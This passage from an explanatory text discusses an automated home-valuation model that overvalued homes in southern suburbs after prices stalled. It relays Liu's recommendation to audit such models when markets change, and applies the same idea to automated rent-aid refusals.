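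The same model brought no such improvement in the suburbs. Assessments in the northern suburbs were already fairly accurate. In the southern suburbs, the prices of cheaper homes had risen fast and then stalled in the year the model was introduced, so its new values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen most. Liu therefore recommends auditing such models when the market changes instead of once a year. A city that automates rent aid could likewise recheck a sample of refusals whenever local rents jump or employers change how they report wages.
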